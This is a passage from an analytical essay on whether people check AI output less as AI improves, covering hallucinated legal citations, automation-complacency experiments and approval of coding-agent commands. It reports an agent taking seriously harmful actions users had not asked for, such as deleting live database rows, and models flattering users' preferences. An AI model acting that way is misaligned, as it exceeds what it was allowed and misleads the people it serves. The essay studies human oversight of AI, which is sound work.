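The best evidence for the critic comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous AI models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed.

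For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it went from 15.5% to 23.3%, rising in every pair. The models hadn't changed, and voters' preferences between them hardly had, since the stronger model of a pair still won the same share of the decisive votes in 2024. New sceptics joining were at most only part of the explanation, because the same voters became harsher over time. People who arrived in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived in 2023.

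Meanwhile the models on the site got much better. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model of August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model of May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved.

If this happens in ordinary use, users may not perceive fewer failures as AI improves, and the quiet period may never come. Chen and colleagues think voters may have raised their standards for an acceptable answer, or scrutinised answers more closely and found more flaws. In the second case, v would have risen.

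Chatbot Arena votes are limited evidence of how alert ordinary users are, because people visit the site to judge answers. They see two answers side by side, and when the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Someone using a single chatbot doesn't get that clue. A vote of "both are bad" can also mean that the answers were dull or missed the point, and someone can find AI prose tiresome and still trust its figures. The votes show that satisfaction with AI doesn't automatically rise as the technology improves, but they don't show that people keep checking facts.

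### What lawyers did after the first publicised case

In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* over court papers in which a lawyer had cited cases that ChatGPT made up. The case was reported worldwide. Willison (2025) recalled hoping at the time that it would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against the same mistake, and called that hope naive.

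Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law in Paris, has since collected court decisions about AI-generated fake material. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists *Mata* with ten invented cases. It had 129 cases when The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* described it in 2025, more than 30 of them from May 2025 alone. By the end of December it had 712, and judges had written about 90% of those decisions that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

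So publicity did not stop the mistake, but the numbers are weaker evidence about alertness than they seem. Charlotin collects decisions where a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. Nobody knows how many people used AI for their filings without trouble. That number must have grown a lot, so the failure rate per filing could have fallen throughout.

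The people involved also differ between cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Many of them had probably never heard of *Mata*, and the first failure they noticed was the one in front of the judge. The belief rule describes what one person learns from repeated experience, so we can't learn much about it from a long list of first offences. It would be more useful to know how often lawyers repeated the mistake after judges penalised them.

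Professionals are a fairer test of whether publicity keeps users alert. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries that involve a lawyer and found 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. Most entries don't identify the tool used. Of the 117 that do, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but between 30 and 40 mention products sold specifically to lawyers. A lawyer who had read about *Mata* might well have switched to one of those products and felt safe. But according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 article found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up documents before answering. Lawyers who switch products after a scandal may be responding to it, but they still have to check the output.

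The numbers then started to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reports a worldwide fall in the second and third quarters.

The fall is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin often finds decisions long after judges write them. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they cover the whole collection, 944 decisions date from before 2026, about 230 more than he had found by the end of 2025. Late discoveries will probably raise the third quarter's count more than the first's, and the gap between the two is only 86.

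Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the drop in cases, and he doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. The drop would support the critic if lawyers had become more careful, because that would suggest failures keep people alert. But if the tools simply fail less often, lawyers are entering the quiet period that the critic said would never come.

The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. In Legal Reader's figures for 3,609 errors, 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Anyone can expose an invented case by searching for it, but someone has to read the judgment to notice a misdescription. If better models eliminate invented citations first, the failure rate and the share of failures that people notice will both fall, which makes users think a tool is safer than it is.

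### Knowing the risk and still not checking

Some people who knew AI's weaknesses very well have still published its errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions Benj Edwards, an AI reporter who lost his job after publishing quotations made up by an AI system. It also mentions a book about how AI reshapes reality, in which the *New York Times* found several confabulated or misattributed quotations. Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (2026) describes AI hallucinations in a report on AI by one of the world's largest accounting firms.

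These writers probably knew that AI sometimes makes things up, but perhaps they thought this particular answer looked fine. Axios suggests that using AI tools encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct. It adds that double-checking can take up the time AI saved, and cites a March 2026 paper on service workers, who failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

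If checking takes time and nobody rewards it, people may check less even though their perceived risk hasn't changed, so step 2 can happen without step 1. The critic could therefore be right about quiet periods without showing that people keep checking. This decline in checking wouldn't be complacency, since no run of good performance caused it, and better information about error rates wouldn't fix it. Employers would have to give people time to check and notice whether they did.

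Surveys of trust are limited evidence of whether users are alert, because someone can tell a pollster that AI is unreliable and paste an AI answer into a report that afternoon. A survey would help only if it asked the same people what they believed, how much they used AI, and what they had done with the last few answers AI gave them. Bad publicity doesn't prevent use. The EBU cites a Reuters Institute finding that 7% of people who get news online, and 15% of those under 25, use AI assistants for it.

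### Whether institutions can be alert on users' behalf

People eat in restaurants without testing the food because inspectors do it for them. Perhaps AI users can safely relax in the same way if laboratories, courts and regulators stay alert.

A laboratory can test its models, watch how they behave, and pause or withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. This lowers the true failure rate p but doesn't raise v, and by sparing users the worst failures it gives them fewer warnings. A laboratory also can't see most of the errors that matter to a particular user. If a summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy, only someone who has read the notes can tell.

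AI agents, which take actions on computer systems as well as writing text, may be an exception. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a small misunderstanding by an agent can modify data or alter permissions. Such an error is worse than a wrong sentence but may be easier to notice, because when an agent interferes with somebody else's system, the owner has good reason to complain. Laboratories would then hear about these failures and could act on them. But an office worker would learn almost nothing from an agent breaking into a system about whether yesterday's AI summary was accurate, so a public scandal, or even a pause in development, might not change how carefully that worker checks AI output.

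Courts are probably the best case for institutional alertness, since opposing lawyers have a motive to find mistakes and judges can punish them. But judges use AI too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order from a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a non-existent appeal decision, misidentified parties and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. In October 2026 the appeal court vacated the judge's later injunction and moved the case to another judge. An Oklahoma judge has admitted to a ruling with two fictitious citations from ChatGPT. Charlotin also lists a Canadian arbitrator whose award a Quebec court annulled because it rested on authorities that did not exist. In the Mississippi and Quebec cases, another court corrected the mistake because it did its own reading.

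Financial regulators face a harder version of this problem. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that if the authorities depend on the same AI engine as the firms they supervise, they may be unable to identify the resulting fragilities until a crisis has begun. A checker who shares the user's blind spots adds nothing to v. Regulators can't learn much from experience either, because a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend running alternative engines from several vendors, trained on different data.

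Automated checks already work for invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that agreement among three or more models on a citation raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Models invent different references, so comparing their citations exposes the fakes. A simple program that looks only at features of the reference itself, such as the number of authors, also separates real from invented references fairly well. A university or journal could run such checks on every paper, so authors would not need to stay alert to this kind of error. Errors of interpretation are much harder to catch automatically, and two models that have read the same misleading report may well agree about it.

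### Whether the objection weakens as models improve

Queen and Zou tested fifty widely cited findings about language models on twenty newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had become stronger. The analysis is a blog post without peer review, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*.

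The kinds of failure that disappeared matter more than the totals, because the obvious ones seem to be going first. The failures that disappeared include miscounting letters, getting arithmetic wrong in unfamiliar number systems, and inventing references, all of which a user could catch by looking. Those that persisted or grew mostly concern preferences and judgement. For example, models have become more likely to praise whatever the user prefers, and someone who has just read that their plan is excellent has little reason to suspect a mistake. Queen and Zou did not sort the findings by visibility, and there are exceptions, such as models leaking fewer private details when they summarise meetings.

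When a model declines to answer, users can see that it has failed. According to Elite Content Marketer, Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 is 11% more accurate than the model before it and has a hallucination rate 6% higher. Both rates can rise only if the model declines fewer questions, so it must now give confident wrong answers to some questions where the earlier model said "I don't know". Users get more right answers, but the remaining failures are harder to notice.

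But people don't keep using AI for the same things. Someone who finds that a chatbot now handles letters reliably may start giving it contracts, where it goes wrong more often. Topaz makes a related point in the UA.News report, saying that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. As long as users keep moving to harder tasks, they may still run into failures often even while the models improve at any given task, much as voters on Chatbot Arena stayed dissatisfied.

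Visible failures protect the ambitious user more than the settled one. A programmer who tries something new every week will keep seeing code that doesn't run. But a clerk who has used the same tool for two years to summarise the same kind of form, and whose summaries nobody checks against the forms, gets no such reminders, so the objection is weak in that case.

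## How much checking falls as errors become rarer

If a quiet period begins for the clerk with the unchecked summaries, then under step 2 people check less and delegate more. Psychologists have studied the drop in checking for over thirty years, mostly with cockpit gauges and X-ray-like images. They have found that people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare or when a machine takes over the watching. But a larger share of far fewer problems can still be a small number of misses, so these experiments support the AI argument less than they first seem to.

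### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults use a simplified cockpit simulation on a computer. Each person steered a target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation fixed most of them, and the person had ten seconds to spot each one it missed.

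Parasuraman and colleagues had the automation catch 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for some people and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from block to block. They expected consistent automation to cause complacency, because people would make up their minds about it early and stop checking.

The two kinds of group started out about equal, but from the second block to the twelfth, people with the changeable automation spotted significantly more of its failures. They caught over 80% after the fourth block, while people with the constant automation stayed far lower. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last two blocks. Those who had worked with constant automation improved but still did not catch up.

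Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern with 40 people and found that the gap opened after about 20 minutes. When people had nothing to do but watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So people missed failures when other work competed for their attention, as it does in most offices.

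In a less often quoted result, the 1992 report found no significant difference in how well people monitored automation that caught a constant 87.5% of faults and automation that caught a constant 56.25%. The better machine left two faults per block for the person to find, and the worse one left seven. If people missed the same share of each, fewer than a third as many faults got past both machine and person when the machine was better. With 24 people across four versions of the task, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The better machine also missed one fault in eight, far from the one in a thousand at which Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency might still do damage if the whole system broke down.

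### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, see-through photographs, rather like the contents of a bag in an airport scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They were also much quicker to answer that nothing was there when tools were rare.

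Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the rare tool just after pressing the "absent" key. They gave half of their 20 volunteers a second key that reversed the previous answer. Volunteers without this key missed 10% of tools when half the pictures had one, 19% when a tenth did, and 31% when one in fifty did. Volunteers with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and these differences were not statistically significant. Before corrections, the group with the key had missed almost as many tools as the group without it.

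If this is right, an undo button would protect someone who clicks "approve" dozens of times an hour, as long as the action can be undone. It would do less for someone reading a long AI-written report, because they aren't answering every three seconds. Ten volunteers per group is too few to rule out a real rise from 4% to 10%.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the finding applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a 2003 study in which rarity did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy. Later research has gone against them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners were also more likely to miss rare targets, and drivers were more likely to miss rare road hazards. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60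 members of the public and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention, which could affect people who search slowly as easily as those who respond quickly.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people might become worse at telling them from harmless objects, or they might demand more evidence before reporting one. The paper examined these two possibilities separately and found a clear effect only for the second. That shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, but the true figure is probably lower because the shifts were bigger in smaller studies, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

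Demanding more evidence is partly sensible, because a doubtful shape is much more likely to be nothing when one item in a hundred contains a target than when one in two does. People also raise fewer false alarms. In Fleck and Mitroff's uncorrected group, the share of tool-free pictures in which people reported a tool fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. The shift is a mistake only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with tumours and probably is with a wrong drug dose in a patient summary.

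Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was bigger when people learned after each item whether they had been right. They mostly learned that there had been nothing to find. Prompt feedback on AI output may therefore fail to keep users alert, because feedback on a good tool will mostly be reassuring.

Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes broaden a category as its members become rarer. Voters on Chatbot Arena may have done something similar when they called more answers bad as the models improved, since nobody told them whether an answer really was bad. This is a guess, but it would explain how users of the same technology could become both pickier about what they see and worse at catching rare errors.

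### How many errors get through

What AI errors cost on average is the product of four things:

expected loss = N × e × m × s

N is the number of delegated tasks, e is the share in which the AI makes an error, m is the share of those errors that people fail to catch in time, and s is the harm from each missed error. The complacency argument is about m.

In the 2005 search experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half the items contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At those rates, people checking 1,000 items would miss 35 of 500 targets in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. The share missed more than quadruples, but the number missed falls by more than 90%. Even if people missed all ten rare targets, they would miss far fewer than 35.

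The arithmetic holds in general because m cannot exceed 1. If people miss 7% of errors at first, their miss rate can rise by a factor of at most about 14. Unless N grows, cutting the error rate by more than that leaves fewer missed errors however careless people become, and N × e × m approaches zero as e does. The more careful people were at first, the more the error rate has to fall to guarantee fewer missed errors.

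Short of that point, better AI can do more damage. The user described earlier checks every output when errors affect at least 10% of them, and proportionally fewer below that. If this user knows the true error rate and every check works, the number of errors missed in 1,000 outputs is 0 when the AI errs in 10% of them, 25 at 5%, 9 at 1%, and about 1 at 0.1%. Missed errors therefore rise when the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and they return to near zero only when the AI is much more accurate.

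The mobile game Airport Scanner comes close to a real case. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analysed millions of searches from the game, describes detection as varying logarithmically with frequency. If the two groups of items appeared in exactly 1% and 0.15% of bags, players would miss 0.8 of the more common items per 1,000 bags and 1.1 of the rarer ones. The real frequencies must lie further apart, so this calculation overstates misses of the rarer items relative to the more common ones. If the frequencies averaged 3% and 0.05%, for example, players would miss 2.4 and 0.4.

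The players were looking for 78 different things, each with its own rarity. AI errors also vary in how rare they are. A user who often sees clumsy phrasing from a chatbot may stay alert to it but miss the one summary in several thousand that leaves out an allergy.

The last column below shows how much of the improvement the change in behaviour cancelled. In the first row, if people had kept missing 7% of targets, they would have missed 0.7, which is 34.3 fewer than before. They actually missed 3, so the change in behaviour cancelled 2.3 of that reduction.

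| Comparison | Frequency of targets | Share missed | Missed per 1,000 items | Improvement cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools among photographs, 2005 | 50% → 1% | 7% → 30% | 35 → 3 | 7% |
| Tools, no chance to correct | 50% → 2% | 10% → 31% | 50 → 6.2 | 9% |
| Tools, with a correction key | 50% → 2% | 4% → 10% | 20 → 2 | 6% |
| Airport Scanner, worst case | 1% → 0.15% | 8% → 73% | 0.8 → 1.1 | All of it, and more |

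Economists have argued for fifty years about the effect in that last column, which they call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices that American law required in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman estimated that drivers' responses had cancelled almost all of this benefit, with fewer deaths inside cars but more among pedestrians.

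Later work has mostly found a smaller offset. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav concluded in 2003 that seat-belt laws had reduced deaths, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers drove more dangerously. James Hedlund, reviewing the field in 2000, wrote that people compensate for some safety measures and not others, and are unlikely to compensate for one they don't notice.

So a complete offset is possible but looks like the exception. Peltzman's mechanism also differs from a lapse of attention, because a driver who goes faster in a safer car is choosing more exposure to risk in order to arrive sooner. In the formula, that would be a rise in N or s. An AI user who skips a check saves time, but whoever acts on the unchecked document may be harmed, as Peltzman's pedestrians were.

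### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI can lead to worse decisions. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters, hired through an online platform, each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's numeracy, so there was a right answer for every candidate.

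Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. The recruiters knew which they had. They judged four applications without AI and eight for practice with it, then the remaining 32 without feedback, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Those with the 85% AI spent less time on each application, followed the AI's recommendation more often, and made less accurate judgements than those with the 75% AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences.

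The title has become a stock example of complacency, but the paper's results are less dramatic. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-percentage-point gap between the two AIs may well be chance. The clearest difference was in a second measure, which also counted how confident the recruiters were, and it was only just statistically significant. The instructions also described the two AIs differently in several ways ("very well" against "well", "a few mistakes" against "some mistakes"), so we can't tell whether accuracy or wording changed the recruiters' behaviour. Collins is more inclined to believe the findings on time and effort.

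A bigger problem with reading the accuracy result as complacency is that a recruiter who always copied the 85% AI would have scored 85%, but the actual recruiters scored 74.4%. In 1,000 decisions, the AI would have made 150 errors and the recruiters 256, so at least 106 of the recruiters' errors must have come from overruling good advice. N × e × m leaves out these errors because it only counts the AI's own.

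Dell'Acqua's mathematical model leaves them out as well. In it, a person can make the effort to examine the application properly and is then always right. Suppose the person weighs that effort as equal to 0.1 of a correct decision. They then examine the application if the AI's advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and otherwise accept the advice. If the AI is wrong one time in five on a given kind of application, the person examines every one and makes no errors. If it is wrong one time in twenty, the person accepts its advice and makes 5% errors. Accuracy is lowest somewhere in the middle and recovers as the AI approaches perfection, the same pattern as the 0, 25, 9, 1 in the example above.

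The person in this model is better off with the better AI even though more errors get through, because a 5% chance of error is less of a burden than the effort was. The model also depends on effort leading to better decisions, since complacency does harm only if the person could have caught the AI's errors. Dell'Acqua concedes that perfect accuracy is a simplification and argues that the tension would remain without it. But recruiters working unaided were right about 72% of the time, so more effort on its own gave them little chance of beating an AI that was right 85% of the time.

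### Approving what an agent does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a programming agent called Claude Code that writes and runs commands on the user's computer. In its traditional mode, it stops to ask permission before each action. This is a very pure form of checking, since the user only has to read one command and click yes or no.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

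Anthropic ran the test to justify replacing manual approval with automatic review, so it had a reason to want people to look careless. The testers had less to lose because they were working in a practice environment rather than on their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, since those who clicked quickly could have got there more often. But the direction of the change fits the search experiments, as each tester had seen a run of harmless requests before the bad one.

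People caught 70% fewer commands over a session, but the share they missed rose only from about 83% to about 95%, which raises the expected harm by some 14%. The step 2 story, in which careful supervisors gradually relax, fits the airport game better than it fits these testers, who were barely supervising at the start and so couldn't become much more complacent.

Real users' behavior is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of permission requests and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may, but most requests are for routine, safe commands, and if 3% were objectionable, a 97% approval rate could be exactly right. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but people still seem to give more attention to decisions that shape the rest of the work than to small steps,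 which is not complacent.

Users also check individual steps less often as they gain experience. Anthropic published figures on this in February 2026, and CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces the main findings. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between the user's messages.) Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users step in when something seems unusual.

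As users gain experience, they move from checking every action in advance to watching for trouble. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a request instead. The higher rates of interruption and automatic approval therefore don't show that users have become more or less vigilant. Whether watching catches more bad actions than approving each step depends on what the user sees. Watching works well when an agent starts editing the wrong files but poorly when it leaves a security hole in the right ones, and interruption rates don't distinguish these cases.

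Two things besides growing trust could explain the rise. At the time of these figures, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that part of the rise may be people adjusting the product to how they had wanted to work anyway. The figures also compare users with different levels of experience. Those the agent let down badly in the first month probably aren't among the users with 750 sessions, so the experienced group contains the people for whom it worked.

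### Delegating more work, and riskier work

Complacency alone can't keep losses up as errors vanish, so the AI argument holds only if N (the number of items) or s (the harm per miss) grows. In the search example, people would have to process nearly 12 times as many items to get back from 3 missed targets to 35. If they processed twice as many, each miss would have to do almost six times as much harm to cause the same total loss.

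People are delegating more work to AI. In a report on about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic found that the average user of Claude Code spent 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on GitHub (a website where programmers store and share code) with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The longest runs lengthened smoothly across releases of new models, so better models can't be the whole reason, and people were handing over work that earlier models could already have done.

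None of these figures comes with an error rate, so they can't show whether delegation grew faster than the models improved. There is evidence on both for scientific references. Models invent far fewer of them than they did in 2023, yet Topaz and colleagues found in their audit that the share of papers with suspect references had nearly quadrupled by early 2026. If AI caused most of the increase, N grew by more than e × m fell, which more than offset the improvement. Court cases with invented material may show the opposite, since their number fell during 2026 although lawyers presumably didn't use AI any less. So the outcome can go either way, depending on how fast a profession adopts the tools and whether it uses the good ones.

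The evidence on stakes is thinner. An agent that runs commands without approval can delete a database, which a text-only chatbot cannot do. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without approval. By June 2026 almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written one, and the share was rising by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic considered nearly all of those rules broad enough to amount to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off completely.

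Some of that harm happens even when people approve each step. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the AI took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the rate in ordinary use must be far lower. The figure also doesn't show whether the rate is changing.

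Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "calibration debt" for a widening gap between how much people rely on AI and how much reliance its record warrants. In the formula, people would be raising N and s faster than e × m falls. Growth in delegation does not by itself show such a gap. A firm that gives an agent ten times the work, at a fifth of the former rate of missed errors, has twice the losses and ten times the output, and may be right to do so. Whether greater delegation leads to fragility depends on s, particularly on whether a missed error does more harm once people have lost the ability to repair the damage.

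### Colleagues who don't check

The experiments above treat checking as something each person decides alone, but in most workplaces people also see colleagues skip checks without consequences. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this with 400 workers over 100 rounds of tasks. In each round, a worker solves the task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it. Workers tend to pick whichever option looks best given the effort and how good they believe the AI to be. Checking shows a worker how good the answer really was, while accepting it unchecked leaves a weaker and more favorable impression, as happens to the user who never notices plausible errors.

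Biswas then added social proof, a bonus for accepting answers unchecked that is larger the more of a worker's contacts did so in the previous round. In a setting with hard tasks and a poor AI, raising the strength of this bonus from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of tasks that workers checked from 0.29 to 0.002. Overreliance, measured by weighting unchecked answers by how wrong they were, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The AI didn't improve, so imitation was enough to make checking collapse without anything like Minsky's calm. But overreliance less than doubled while checking fell more than a hundredfold, again because workers had been checking less than a third of the tasks to begin with.

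Connecting the workers did not by itself raise overreliance. When they shared only their experiences of the AI, their opinions of it became more alike, but overreliance stayed at about 0.30. Overreliance changed when influential workers shared their opinions instead of their experiences, and it mostly fell, when those workers were cautious.

The simulation also supports the formula on the effect of better AI. On hard tasks without social proof, workers trusted a good AI more than a poor one (0.83 against 0.50), yet overreliance was less than half as high (0.12 against 0.28). Workers accepted more of the good AI's answers, but fewer of those answers were wrong.

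Biswas tried three remedies in a population where social proof had already cut checking to 0.04. Making checking visible, so that workers were more inclined to check when their contacts did, raised checking to almost 1.00 and cut overreliance to zero. Weakening the social proof for unchecked use by 40% raised checking only to 0.17. Making checks easier raised it to 0.12 and did not reduce workers' losses from bad choices.

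This ranking is less informative than it looks, because Biswas set the pull of visible checking at 1.0 and the pull of unchecked use at 0.3. Weaker versions of the first remedy gave only a partial recovery. A firm would also need a way to make checking visible, since a checked memo looks the same as an unchecked one. Biswas has not fitted the model to data, and offers the results as hypotheses about the direction of effects.

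Checking declined gradually in Biswas's simulation, with no sudden tipping point, although the abstract describes the population as tipping into collective overreliance. Biswas derived a simplified equation in which a tipping point can exist if the pull of social proof, multiplied by how decisively workers choose the better option, exceeds 4. The product reached 6 in the simulation, but populations that started out trusting the AI still ended up in the same place as those that started out distrusting it, at every strength of social proof, because the workers differed from one another and their circumstances kept changing. Checking therefore comes back once the social pull weakens, unlike skill in Lambiotte's model, where people could stay reliant on AI after the original reason had gone. Biswas expects real workplaces to lose the habit of checking gradually too, which would be harder for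 a manager to notice than a sudden collapse.

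## What happens to work when AI is taken away

A firm whose staff have stopped checking AI output can tell them to start again at any time, but this helps only if they can still tell good work from bad and there are enough of them to do the checking. In step 3 of the AI argument, reliance is supposed to reduce this fallback capacity, as borrowing reduces a bank's margin of safety.

A firm can lose its ability to work without AI in three ways. Skills fade in people who had them, newcomers never acquire them, and the organisation drops the staff, procedures and suppliers it would need. All three are harder to measure than the fall in a bank's margin when it borrows more against the same capital, which happens the same day and which its accountants can calculate. Nearly all the experiments are about skills.

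### Doctors who worked with AI for three months

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

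The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience can't explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics gave the free slots to patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, and either could explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall remained, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

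The detection rate with AI is the result hardest to explain by a simple loss of skill. In the Polish clinics, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. If the patients differed, part of the fall without AI was also unrelated to skill.

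Five doctors, all women, account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. A group that starts unusually high tends to drop back anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain why the clinics with the best starting rates lost the most. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so any adenomas the doctors were missing were mostly less dangerous ones.

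Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

A later trial tested for the effect and didn't find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and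 then to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, which may have made them look less carefully on days without it. If so, the doctors had lost attention rather than skill, and their attention would return once the AI was gone for good. A clinic would then do worst in the first days of an outage and improve as the outage continued, rather than suffer from a loss of skill that had built up while it used AI.

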